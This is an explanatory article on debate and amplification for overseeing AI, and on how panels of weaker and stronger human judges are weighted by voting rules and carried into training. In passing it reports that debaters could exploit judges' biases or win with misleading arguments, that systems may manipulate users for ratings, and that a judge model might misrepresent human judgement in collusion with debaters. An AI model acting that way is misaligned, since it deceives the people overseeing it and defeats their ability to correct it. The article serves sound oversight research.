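# Fair participation of weaker judges in debate-based AI oversight

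## Debate, amplification and the people who judge

Debate and amplification, both published by OpenAI researchers in 2018, are proposed methods that people could use to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides which argued better. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, which AI assistants answer. Both methods use human judgement as a training signal, so the AI system learns to produce what the people in the protocol approve of. People differ in how well they judge, so any such protocol determines, by design or by accident, how much each person's judgement counts.

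### Why supervision gets harder

A person can teach an AI system a task by demonstrating it or by scoring the system's attempts. Scoring works even when the person could not do the task. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip, where hardly anyone could steer the robot through the movement but anyone can see whether it went well.

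Scoring fails when the person cannot tell a good attempt from a bad one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale" and includes economic policy and the security of a large computer network among them. Developers could judge an economic policy by growth some years later, but a system learns very slowly from feedback like that. They usually use a proxy instead, which is something easy to measure that tends to correlate with what they want. Training hard on a proxy can break that correlation. For example, a system rewarded for users' reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

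The problem gets worse as systems become more capable, because their wrong answers become more plausible. A system need not intend to deceive for this to happen. Irving and Askell point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that a system that learns from human data may have no notion of truth apart from what people say the best answer is. If people rate a smooth falsehood above an awkward truth, training favours the falsehood. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system.

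### How a debate works

A person who cannot find the flaw in an answer may still recognise it when someone points it out. The criticism may have a flaw of its own, which a reply can expose, and so on. Irving and colleagues turn this regress into a game between two AI systems, which can be two copies of one model:

1. Both systems receive a question.
2. Each system states an answer.
3. The two take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
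4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The verdict becomes the reward. One system gains what the other loses, and training pushes both towards whatever wins verdicts.

After training, a user can take the system's opening answer and skip the debate.

Irving and Askell illustrate the game with a person who wants to know where to go on vacation. One debater, Red, proposes Alaska. The other, Blue, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Red objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The traveller had not considered this, and Alaska now looks better. Blue replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Red has no reply and loses.

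The judge in this debate never hears about jet lag or the price of the flight. Red could have argued instead that Bali is too hot and Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but would have lost that argument too, because it is January. A skilled Red will have chosen the objection most likely to win, so its failure is evidence that the other objections would also have failed. A short debate can therefore stand in for a very long analysis, provided the debaters know which objections are strong.

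The scheme depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues state as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as an empirical matter and support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. In the analogy, the judge is a fast but limited algorithm J that reads a question q and returns true or false. Alone, J can settle only easy questions. If Red may add a statement x to convince J, the protocol settles questions of the form ∃x J(q, x), meaning whether there is some x that J accepts. If Blue may then reply with y, Red wins only when ∃x ∀y J(q, x, y), meaning that J accepts some statement of Red's whatever Blue replies. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate with a suitable J can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes problems J would take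 far too long to solve directly.

Counting all the primes up to some very large number is a problem of this kind. Red states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of the half-counts must be false, and Blue says which. They repeat this on the half Blue picks until one number is left, and J tests whether it is prime. J only has to do some additions and subtractions and one primality test, and against a competent Blue, Red can win only by giving the true total at the start.

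In the proof, the designer can pick the judge J to suit the problem, and J performs consistently. Human judges have prior beliefs, and people often rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps only judges above some threshold of ability. They also cannot rule out needing thousands or tens of thousands of people to make millions of short judgements in total, even though a model that predicts human verdicts could judge many of the debates. The judges in a group that large will differ in ability.

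### Amplification as a tree of questions

Amplification gives the person more to do. In Christiano and colleagues' version, a person H receives a question Q and thinks of a subquestion whose answer would help. A copy of the AI system X answers it. H asks another subquestion, perhaps in light of that answer, and after a fixed number of these steps combines the results into an answer to Q. X then learns to give H's final answer to Q directly. With the improved X's help, H can answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

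At first the model X answers at random, so the human H does all the useful work and X only learns the simple answers. Later H becomes more of a coordinator. If all goes well, X eventually approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. The team also inherits H's standards, because nothing outside H defines a good answer. H's choices about how to combine subanswers set the standard, and those choices usually require value judgements as well as facts.

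The vacation question might split into what the traveller can afford, where the weather is good in January, and which places the traveller can reach on the dates available. Whether the traveller can reach Bali depends on how long it takes to get a passport, which in turn depends on whether a faster service exists. The full tree of questions is too big for anyone to read. The person at any point in the tree sees only one question and the answers directly below it.

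Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. X learned almost as quickly as a system trained on the correct answers. However, a hand-written program played the part of H, and the researchers say their experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real-world questions.

### One path through the tree

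Irving and his co-authors arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification better. Beth Barnes, interviewed by AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI alignment research, also introduces debate as a close relative of amplification with the same implicit tree behind it. Irving explains the connection in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). Suppose a person has split a question into three subquestions and has an answer to each. If all three answers are right, the person can build the main answer from them. If the person doubts them, it helps to know which is most likely to be false, and a debater has a strong incentive to point to it. The argument then moves down to that subquestion, where the same choice comes up again.

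A debate transcript traces a single path through the tree of amplification. The exchange about passports, for example, goes from the destination to the passport to the expedited service. If the answers on that path are correct, they can be a reason to trust the rest of the tree, because an opponent picked the path as the weakest part. If strong debaters look for a false subanswer and never find one, the tree contains none.

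Much depends on the word "strong". Irving's own counterexample is a debate over whether black swans exist, in a world that contains exactly one. A debater who denies that any exist can challenge the opponent to produce the bird. The opponent may be unable to find it, in which case the false answer wins even though the judge reasoned correctly.

The two protocols also differ in who looks for the relevant considerations. In basic amplification, the person does. Irving imagines well-meaning people assessing a job application who never think to ask whether the applicant's white- or black-sounding name is affecting them. Because nobody asks that subquestion, no assistant answers it, and the bias is passed up the tree. In a debate, one of the AI systems can raise the issue, and the judge only has to recognise that it is a good point. This is easier for the judge, but it also limits them to giving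 a verdict unless the designers let them ask questions.

### Weaker than the debaters, or weaker than fellow judges

In most research on "weak judges", the judge is weak relative to the AI systems under supervision. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a judge weaker than the model that wrote an answer can label that answer better after a debate than after consultancy, a comparison protocol in which a single AI argues for one answer. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the judge is weaker than the models that advise it, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) includes training runs with a deliberately weakened model as judge. Debate is meant for judges who are weak in this sense, and if it works as hoped, every human judge will one day be weaker than the debaters.

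Fair participation depends on how the judges compare with each other, so a weaker judge here means one who reaches correct verdicts less often than the other judges in the same protocol. Suppose three people judge correctly in 80, 75 and 60 debates out of a hundred. The debaters could be far more capable than all three, but only the person with 60 might be given less weight than the other two. Irving and colleagues raised this possibility at the outset when they suggested a majority vote of several judges as a remedy for human error, with extra weight for the better judges if they can be identified. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing debate experiments assign only one judge to each debate, which rules out any comparison between judges, and adds panels of three to seven.

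A weaker judge is easily confused with a minority judge, one whose verdict differs from that of most of the panel. A judge's ability shows over many debates, but the same judge can be in the minority on one debate and in the majority on the next, and the dissenter may be the best judge on the panel. Carro and colleagues recorded their judges' beliefs before each debate and distinguished those who began with a true general belief about the topic from those who began with a false one. If one judge holds the true belief and the rest of the panel holds the false one, that judge starts in the minority but is correct.

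Judges can also differ in their values. In a debate about where to go on vacation, a judge who prefers cold to heat may choose Alaska without getting any facts wrong. Irving and Askell expect disagreements over what is good to persist between individuals and cultures, even among people with unlimited time and knowledge. Where a question depends on such a disagreement, there may be no correct verdict, in which case no judge can be weaker than another on that question.

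An organiser who wants to weight judges by ability may have trouble telling poor judgement from other causes of disagreement. Irving and colleagues mention comparing each person with the majority vote as one way to find the better judges. A judge who makes mistakes scores poorly on this measure, but so does one who has unusual values or who alone was right. Tests with known answers avoid the problem, but they only work for questions that somebody can already settle.

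### Inclusion, influence and uptake

When a panel rules on a debate, an aggregation rule such as majority vote combines the judges' verdicts into one. A judge can participate to different degrees. Inclusion means that the organisers collect and count the judge's verdict. Influence means that a different verdict from that judge would sometimes change the outcome. Uptake means that someone responds to the judge's questions and reasons, whether or not the outcome changes.

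On a single case, a judge can be included without having any influence. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven language models independently judged whether each of 600 pieces of computer code was correct. Changing one vote can reverse a seven-judge panel's decision only if the split is 4–3 and the vote is one of the four. The panel split 4–3 on 98 pieces. On the other 502, every vote was counted, but no single judge could have changed the result. A judge who was among the four even once still had influence over the run as a whole, because the definition requires only that a judge's vote could "sometimes" change the result.

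Irving and Askell describe an early failure of uptake in an informal debate on a question in theoretical computer science, with experts as debaters and a layperson as judge. Irving, who argued the true side, recalls in the Future of Life Institute interview that the judge misunderstood how he framed the question. The judge interacted very little with the debaters, so Irving never learned of the misunderstanding or corrected it, and the judge decided for the liar. In a second debate, the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged that debate got it right. Two informal debates on different questions prove little. Irving also sees a drawback in letting debaters know more about what a judge is thinking, because they can use that knowledge to exploit the judge's biases.

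A judge can be included in a debate without getting an answer or having any power over the result. Suppose three people judge the debate over Alaska and Bali, and the organisers weight their votes 3, 1 and 1, based on an earlier test of judging ability. The judge with the lowest score asks whether the expedited passport service accepts applicants who, like this traveller, have lost their birth certificate. The debaters know that the top scorer's vote decides the result, so they spend their remaining turns on that judge's worry about air fares and never answer her question. She votes for Alaska, the top scorer votes for Bali, and Bali wins. The two lighter votes total only 2 out of 5 even when they agree, so hers could not have changed this result or any other. The organisers broke no rule, since they invited her question, recorded her verdict and counted it at the announced weight, but they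 still ignored her view. Answering her question would not have given her vote any power, but the top scorer would have read the answer too.

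## Voting theory: when a counted vote cannot change the result

The organisers who weighted three votes 3, 1 and 1 in the debate over Alaska and Bali may have had a good reason. The two judges with a weight of 1 can never change the verdict, but these weights can still give it the best possible chance of being correct. Whether they do, or instead waste good judgement, depends on how accurate each judge is and how often the judges make the same mistakes.

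### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the founding result in 1785. His theorem makes four assumptions:

- The group chooses between two answers, and one of them is correct.
- Every member has the same probability p of voting for the correct answer, and p is above one half.
- The members err independently, so one member's mistake makes another's no more or less likely.
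- The answer with more votes wins.

For an odd number of members n, the probability that the majority is correct is

P(n) = Σ C(n, h) · p^h · (1 − p)^(n − h), summed from h = (n + 1)/2 to h = n,

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose h members out of n. P(n) rises as the group grows and approaches 1. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, work out some values. When each member is right 60% of the time, three members reach 0.648 and seven reach 0.710. At 80% each, three members reach 0.896 and seven reach 0.967.

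If p is below one half, the theorem implies that a larger group is more likely to be wrong. As *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out, majority voting among debate judges could therefore strengthen weakly good judgement or make weakly bad judgement worse.

Condorcet's group has no weaker judges, because everyone has the same probability p of voting correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes unequal ability as the main threat to the claim that larger groups decide better. A new member's vote can cancel someone else's error, but the new member may also be much less accurate than the existing members. Under simple majority, adding such a member can make the group less accurate overall.

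### Weighting each vote by the judge's odds

An organiser who knows each judge's accuracy can do better than one vote each. The most accurate rule gives each judge the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and picks the answer with the greater total weight. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the judge's odds of being right, so a judge who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. Nitzan and Paroush published the rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley had proved it separately. The same mathematics already existed in research on pattern recognition.

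The rule picks the answer that makes the observed votes more probable. Suppose both answers are equally likely to be correct before the vote, and the judges in group A vote for Red while those in group B vote for Blue. If Red's answer is correct, everyone in A is right and everyone in B is wrong. Because the judges err independently, the probability of these votes is the product of p for each judge in A and 1 − p for each judge in B. If Blue's answer is correct, the two groups swap places. The first probability divided by the second equals the product of the odds, p/(1 − p), for the judges in A divided by the same product for the judges in B. Red's answer is therefore more likely to be correct when A has the larger product. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the panel can add up weights.

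Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, show why no rule can do better than the log-odds rule. They pair each pattern of right and wrong judges with its reverse, in which the right judges are wrong and the wrong judges are right. Both cases can produce the same votes but with opposite correct answers, so no rule can be correct in both. The log-odds rule is correct in the more probable of the two.

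A judge with an accuracy of 0.5 does no better than chance and gets a weight of zero. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so the panel treats that judge's vote as evidence for the other answer. Shapley and Grofman note that if one answer was more likely from the start, the panel should require more than half the total weight before choosing the less likely one, but the judges' weights stay the same.

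### Worked panels

In a panel with one judge who is right 90% of the time and two who are each right 60% of the time, the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker judges have a combined weight of about 0.81, so the strong judge always decides, and the panel is right 90% of the time. Under simple majority it would be right 79.2% of the time.

The gap comes entirely from debates in which both weaker judges disagree with the strong one, which happens in 180 out of a thousand. The strong judge is right in 144 of these and the weaker pair in 36. Under simple majority, the pair's verdict always wins, so 36 of these debates are decided correctly instead of 144, a net loss of 108 correct verdicts.

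Enough weaker judges can overrule the strong one if they all agree. A judge with accuracy 0.6 has odds of 1.5 to 1 of being right, and one with accuracy 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1. Five weaker judges who agree have combined odds of about 7.6 to 1, which is too low to overrule the strong judge, but six have about 11.4 to 1. On a panel of one strong judge and six weaker ones, all six disagree with the strong judge in only about 8 debates in a thousand. They are right in slightly more than half of those, so accuracy rises only from 0.900 to 0.901.

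Weaker judges make a larger difference when they are somewhat more accurate. With one judge at 0.9 accuracy and three at 0.7, the strong judge's vote has a weight of 2.20 and each of the others has 0.85. The three weaker judges have a combined weight of 2.54, so they outvote the strong judge when they all disagree with it. They are all right and the strong judge is wrong in 3.43% of debates, while they are all wrong and the strong judge is right in 2.43%. Weighted voting therefore raises accuracy from 0.900 to 0.910.

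Weaker judges can also settle disagreements between strong ones. Shapley and Grofman consider a panel of two judges with accuracy 0.9 and three with accuracy 0.6. The log-odds rule follows the two strong judges when they agree and the majority of the other three when they disagree. The panel's accuracy under this rule is 0.927, compared with 0.900 for either strong judge alone and 0.877 for simple majority.

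### Pivotal votes, dummies and the Banzhaf index

A vote is pivotal if changing it, with all the others fixed, would change the result. A judge whose vote is never pivotal, however the others vote, is a dummy voter. On the panel with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, both weaker judges are dummy voters under the log-odds rule, even though their votes are counted.

The Banzhaf index measures how influence is divided among judges. A judge is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition's combined weight would not be enough to win without that judge. A judge's index is the number of winning coalitions to which that judge is critical, divided by the sum of these counts for all judges.

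On the panel with one judge at 0.9 and three at 0.7, eight coalitions can win:

- The strong judge with any one of the others wins. There are three such pairs, and both members are critical.
- The strong judge with any two of the others wins. There are three such trios, and only the strong judge is critical.
- All four judges together win, and nobody is critical.
- The three weaker judges together win, and all three are critical.

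The strong judge is critical six times and each of the three weaker judges twice, for a total of twelve. The index is therefore one half for the strong judge and one sixth for each weaker judge. On the panel of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the index is 1 for the 0.9 judge and 0 for the other two.

The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but accurate judges tend to agree. In the four-judge panel, a weaker judge's vote is pivotal when the other two weaker judges both oppose the strong one. If every judge voted by tossing a coin, this would happen in 25% of debates. At the judges' actual accuracies, it happens in 13%, while the strong judge's vote is pivotal in 63%.

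Neither measure can be read directly from the weights. In Shapley and Grofman's five-judge panel, the weights 0.47, 0.47, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02 always produce the same results as 0.32, 0.20, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.15. A judge with 2% of the weight in the first set has as much influence as a judge with 15% in the second, so an organiser who publishes the weights has not yet told the judges whether their votes matter.

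Influence can also change abruptly when accuracy changes slightly. Suppose three judges have accuracies of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60, which correspond to odds of 4, 3 and 1.5 to 1. The two less accurate judges have combined odds of 4.5 to 1, enough to overrule the best judge, so any two judges can outvote the third. The best judge has more than three times the weight of the weakest, but all three have a Banzhaf index of one third. The log-odds rule therefore gives the same result as simple majority, and the panel is right 81% of the time.

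If the weakest judge's accuracy falls below 4/7, or about 0.571, the best judge decides alone, even though the other two judges' weights have not changed. The weakest and middle judges are then both dummies, although the middle judge is right three times out of four.

### When the organiser has to estimate accuracy

No organiser knows a judge's true accuracy. Suppose the organisers test the weakest judge from the last panel, whose true accuracy is 0.60, on 50 debates with known answers. About one time in three, the judge will get 28 or fewer right, and the organisers will estimate the judge's accuracy at 0.56 or lower. Even if they knew the other two accuracies exactly, the log-odds rule would then wrongly make two judges dummies. This mistake would lower the panel's accuracy by only one percentage point, from 0.81 to 0.80, so the organisers would be unlikely to notice it.

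Berend and Kontorovich show that when organisers have to estimate judges' accuracies from a finite test, no rule is best for every possible set of true accuracies. Under log-odds weights, a judge who gets ten out of ten right on a short test receives an infinite weight. For short tests they analyse a less extreme weight, the judge's score minus one half. If the scores are accurate, a judge at 0.9 has a weight of 0.4 and a judge at 0.6 has a weight of 0.1, so five weaker judges can overrule the strong one, compared with six under log-odds weights. However, a panel with these weights makes less use of a single outstanding judge. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) also puts upper and lower bounds on the weights, because the optimal ones can cause problems in practice.

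When the correct answers are unknown, an organiser can compare each judge with the majority vote, as Irving and colleagues suggest. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, propose using a judge's rate of agreement with the majority, minus one half, as an approximate weight for that judge's vote. This makes sense for a large group whose majority is nearly always right, because agreeing with the majority is then almost the same as being right.

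Weighting judges by how often they agree with the majority can produce badly wrong weights on a small panel, partly because each judge's own vote counts toward the majority. On the panel with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the strong judge agrees with the majority in 82% of debates and each weaker judge in 76%. The resulting weights are 0.32, 0.26 and 0.26, so any two judges can outvote the third. The weaker judges gain influence, but accuracy drops to 0.792, the same as under simple majority.

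### When accuracy varies from question to question

A single accuracy figure is an average over different kinds of question. Suppose one of the judges with an accuracy of 0.6 knows a great deal about visas, and a quarter of the debates are about visas. This judge is right in 90% of the visa debates and 50% of the rest, which averages 60%. The strong judge is right in 75% of the visa debates and 95% of the rest, which averages 90%. The third judge is right in 60% of both kinds.

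If each judge's weight depends only on its average accuracy, the strong judge decides every debate, and the visa specialist is a dummy even in visa debates, which it judges best. The panel is then right 90% of the time. Setting weights separately for each topic lets the specialist decide the visa debates and leaves the rest to the strong judge, which raises accuracy to nearly 94%.

Organisers could also let judges report how confident they are. Dietrich, in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, extends the log-odds result to inputs other than votes, including degrees of belief. A judge whose accuracy is usually 0.6 may sometimes be 95% sure. If that confidence is justified, the judge's weight for that debate is 2.94, which is enough to outvote a colleague whose accuracy is 0.9. The method depends on judges knowing when they are likely to be right. A judge who is always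 95% sure but right only 60% of the time would get far too much weight and make the result much less reliable.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Independence is the hardest assumption to defend for a debate panel. Secret ballots stop judges from copying each other, but they do not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence among the common causes that lead voters to err together. The judges all read the same transcript, so one persuasive falsehood can mislead them all.

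Suppose that judges are right 70% of the time in ordinary debates and only 20% of the time in misleading ones, and that one debate in five is misleading. Each judge is then right 60% of the time overall. In Condorcet's model, a large enough panel of such judges would almost always be right. In this example, adding judges makes the panel more likely to be right in ordinary debates but less likely to be right in misleading ones, so its overall accuracy cannot exceed 80%.

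Even a little copying can make a large group much less accurate. Grofman and colleagues describe a large group in which every member is right 60% of the time when voting independently, but one vote in five follows an opinion leader, who is also right 60% of the time. When the leader is wrong, the copied votes are wrong too, and only 60% of the remaining four fifths are right. Correct votes then make up 48% of the total, just short of a majority. The group is therefore wrong whenever its leader is, which makes it no more accurate than one person.

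Shared errors therefore weaken the case for letting a group of weaker judges overrule a strong one. If the six judges at 0.6 always vote the same way, their votes provide no more evidence than one of them, and the judge at 0.9 should prevail. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating such judges as a bloc, finding the best rule within the bloc and then giving the bloc one weight. The right weight depends on how strongly the judges' errors correlate. Researchers have measured this correlation for panels of language models.

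Mistakes can also be spread across judges in a way that helps the panel. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, an opponent has just enough resources to deceive one of three judges, so exactly one is certain to be wrong, and nobody knows which. If the other two are each right 90% of the time, a judge picked at random is right 60% of the time, but a majority of the three is right 81% of the time. With three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority would be right only 64.8% of the time. A unanimous verdict from the panel in the example is always wrong, because the deceived judge voted for it.

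### Majority, weights, veto and lot

Besides simple majority and log-odds weights, an organiser could choose a veto, under which the panel accepts a proposed answer only if no judge objects, or could draw one judge by lot and follow that judge's verdict. The table compares these four rules for two of the panels above. It assumes that judges err independently and vote as they believe. For the veto, it also assumes that half the proposed answers are correct. In the last two columns, the figure for the lot is the chance of being drawn.

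| Rule | Accuracy, panel of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | Accuracy, panel of 0.80, 0.75, 0.60 | Chance that a judge at 0.6 is pivotal, first panel | Chance that the judge at 0.60 is pivotal, second panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 0.792 | 0.810 | 0.420 | 0.350 |
| Log-odds weights | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0 | 0.350 |
| Veto | 0.654 | 0.670 | 0.290 | 0.325 |
| Judge drawn by lot | 0.700 | 0.717 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

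Giving the weakest judge an equal vote lowers accuracy by almost eleven percentage points on the first panel but not at all on the second, where simple majority is already the most accurate rule. An organiser can calculate this loss, but whether accuracy should settle the matter is an ethical question. The loss may be small for larger panels. Shapley and Grofman expect simple majority to come close to the best rule in large groups, and about forty independent judges with accuracy 0.6, voting by simple majority, match a single judge with accuracy 0.9.

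Under the veto, an answer is accepted only if every judge approves it, so any one judge can block it. The veto has the lowest accuracy in the table because it rejects so many correct answers, but it is good at keeping out wrong ones. The first panel accepts 1.6% of wrong answers under a veto, compared with 10% under log-odds weights and 20.8% under simple majority. If accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a correct one, the veto may be the better choice.

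A criminal jury that must be unanimous works differently because any juror can block either verdict and keep the jury deliberating. Grofman and colleagues report that in models of such juries, requiring only a simple majority convicts fewer innocent people and frees fewer guilty ones than requiring unanimity. Some of these results assume that a correct minority is no more likely to persuade the majority than an incorrect minority of the same size. If judges who are right can persuade others more easily, requiring unanimity might do better.

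A weaker judge may also have a veto and choose never to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a voter who cares only about a correct outcome should consider the cases in which their vote would change the result. On the panel of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, a weaker judge's objection matters only if the other two approve. Their approval favors the answer being correct by 13.5 to 1, while the judge's own doubt counts against it by only 1.5 to 1. The judge should therefore approve despite the doubt. If both weaker judges reason this way, they approve everything and the strong judge decides alone, just as under the weights 3, 1 and 1. Real judges may not be this calculating, and many people want to vote as they believe whatever the effect.

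Drawing one judge by lot to decide guarantees every judge some influence. The panel's accuracy is then the average of the judges' accuracies, whether or not they make the same mistakes. However, this method loses the main benefit of a panel, because the other judges cannot correct the chosen judge's error. An organiser can improve accuracy by giving better judges a higher chance of being drawn. If the strong judge on the first panel has a one in two chance and each of the others has a one in four chance, accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.75.

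The organiser could also use the lot to choose between rules. Suppose the first panel normally uses log-odds weights but switches to simple majority in one debate out of ten, picked at random after the judges have voted. Accuracy falls from 0.900 to about 0.889. Each weaker judge, who would otherwise be a dummy, has a pivotal vote in about 4% of debates.

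## How debate training carries judges' verdicts to the debaters

A voting rule decides who wins a single debate. In training, the result also becomes a reward, and the debaters change how they argue to get more of it. A judge who could never swing a majority can still affect what the debaters learn to say if the reward depends on the share of votes. However, a judge may have no effect, even with a full vote, if no argument would change that vote.

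### From a verdict to a reward

People cannot judge every debate in a long training run, so developers train a judge model, which predicts human verdicts and takes the place of the judges. Irving described the plan in the Future of Life Institute interview in 2019. A verdict travels to the debaters in five steps:

1. Organisers choose the judges and may train them.
2. The judges read transcripts and give verdicts.
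3. The organisers pool the verdicts into one data set, in which each transcript has a winner as its label.
4. The judge model learns to predict the label from the transcript.
5. The debaters hold new debates, the judge model scores them, and training favours whatever scored well.

A view can be excluded at the first step. Irving points out that organisers have a great deal of control here, since they can choose people who are better or worse at judging and instruct them as much as they like. Anyone they leave out has no influence on the debaters. A chosen judge's influence depends on how many labels they supply. A judge who spends ten minutes on a debate produces half as many labels per hour as one who spends five, so an organiser who hires both for the same hours unintentionally gives the slower judge half the weight.

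Rounding removes more information from the verdicts. If seven judges rule on the same debate and the organisers store only the majority's choice, a 4–3 split and a 7–0 split produce the same label. Developers can also round the judge model's output. If the model gives Red a 65% chance of winning, they can use 0.65 as the reward or round it up to a win. If they round, an argument that raises the figure to 0.67 earns Red nothing extra.

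After training, a user may want more assurance than the system's opening answer provides. Irving suggests simulating a thousand debates on the question, with the judge model deciding each one. No person judges these debates, so a human judge can affect the outcome only through what the models learned during training.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives the judge model a similar role in a 2025 safety case sketch, which sets out what a developer would have to show before using a debate-trained system for research inside an AI company. The judge model, S, imitates human judgement, H, which "could be an average or sample of multiple human judges". The developer has to show that H is not systematically too far from the truth and that S is not too far from H. UK AISI expects random errors to cancel out during training. Its main concern about S is that the judge model might deliberately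 misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. But if H is an average, S can match it perfectly without predicting any one judge's verdicts.

### What pooled labels hide

When a judge model learns from pooled verdicts, the best it can do is report the share of judges who would choose each side. Call its estimate of Red's chance s. A common training method penalises the model by −ln s when the label is Red and by −ln(1 − s) when it is Blue. If a fraction p of the judges choose Red, the average penalty is

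L(s) = −p ln s − (1 − p) ln(1 − s),

which is lowest at s = p. With 70% of the verdicts for Red, the model learns to output 0.7.

The same output fits very different pools of judges. In one pool, every judge is torn and chooses Red seven times out of ten. In another, 70% of the judges always choose Red on this kind of question and the other 30% always choose Blue. A model given the judges' identities could predict every verdict in the second pool and reduce the penalty to zero. Without them, it can only treat the judges' steady disagreement as noise, and the lowest possible penalty is about 0.61 for both pools. More verdicts from the same pool do not lower it, because they arrive in the same proportions.

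Court decisions show how regular such disagreement can be. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted simple decision rules to individual judges in criminal cases. Some judges were much more predictable than others, with the rules failing to explain between 2% and 33% of each judge's decisions. A model fitted to one judge did substantially worse on cases that other judges had decided. One pair of judges disagreed in 94% of the cases involving people aged 24 or younger. If that pair's decisions were pooled, young defendants' outcomes would look close to random, although the defendant's age and the judge's name together would predict most of them. Court judges work with case files and criminal law, so debate judges' disagreements may be more or less regular than theirs. Organisers could find out by recording who gave each verdict.

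Preference-learning researchers use the term "hidden context" for an unrecorded influence on people's ratings. An older technique called jury learning handles one kind of hidden context by keeping track of who gave each rating. The model learns to predict individual raters, and the organiser chooses which simulated raters sit on the jury. In the second pool above, such a model could show that three judges in ten would always choose Blue, but the organiser would still have to decide how many seats to give those judges.

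### What a debater gains by persuading each judge

Let q_i be judge i's share of the judging and P_i(a) the chance that argument a, after the opponent's best reply, persuades judge i. If the reward is the average verdict, or the verdict of one judge drawn at random, a debater's expected reward is

R(a) = Σ q_i · P_i(a), summed over all the judges.

Suppose strong judges do 70% of the judging and weak judges do 30%, and Red has two ways to defend the same answer. Argument X is compact and technical. It persuades strong judges with probability 0.8 and weak judges with probability 0.3, so its overall probability of persuading a judge is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. Argument Y explains each step but leaves less room for detail. It persuades strong judges with probability 0.7 and weak judges with probability 0.6, so its overall probability is 0.67. Training therefore favours Y, so strong judges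 also read the explanation that weak judges needed.

If the weak judges' chance of being persuaded stays at 0.3 whatever Red says, Y is worth only 0.58 and training favours X. The weak judges still do 30% of the judging, but Red gains nothing by addressing them. Switching from X to Y loses Red 0.07 among the strong judges, so Red benefits only if the switch raises the weak judges' chance of being persuaded by more than 0.07/0.3, or about 0.23. A judge's influence on the debaters depends on both the judge's share of the judging and how far an argument can move that judge.

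A majority vote changes the calculation. The table shows Red's chances of winning, assuming that judges of the same strength always agree about a given debate.

| How the winner is chosen | Argument X | Argument Y | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge drawn at random | 0.65 | 0.67 | Y |
| One judge drawn at random, weak judges fixed at 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.58 | X |
| Majority of three judges drawn at random | 0.692 | 0.678 | X |
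| Majority of the whole pool | 0.80 | 0.70 | X |

When the whole pool votes, the strong judges always have a majority, so the weak judges no longer affect Red's choice. A panel of three is enough to reverse the result. Weak judges make 30% of the decisions when each debate has a single judge, but they hold a majority on only 21.6% of three-judge panels. An organiser who replaced single judges with panels of three to reduce careless errors would also train the debaters to explain less.

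The result depends on the judges voting in blocs. If they vote independently, a panel of three still favours Y, but a pool of 70 strong and 30 weak judges would choose Red more than 99.9% of the time with either argument, so Red would have almost no reason to prefer one argument over the other.

If Red finds out who will judge, it can use X for strong judges and Y for weak ones, which raises its expected reward further, to 0.74. Weak judges then get the explanation they need, but strong judges no longer see it.

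The same formula can give easily misled judges too much influence. Suppose argument Z contains a vivid but false comparison. It persuades strong judges with probability 0.65 and weak judges with probability 0.85, so it earns 0.71 and beats both X and Y. Because the weak judges are so easily persuaded, training rewards the debater for misleading everyone. A majority of the whole pool would have favoured X, but only because the strong judges were harder to fool.

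Tests of AI systems as legal decision-makers provide some evidence about persuadable judges. Legal Futures, a trade publication, reports that across 20 systems the stronger advocate model won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and 90% in the more extreme contests. One of the researchers, Dr Suttle, argues that a more persuadable decision-maker gives a greater advantage to whoever can afford the best advocate. In debate, both advocates can be copies of one model, which removes the difference in skill, but a false answer still has an advantage if it is easier to argue for.

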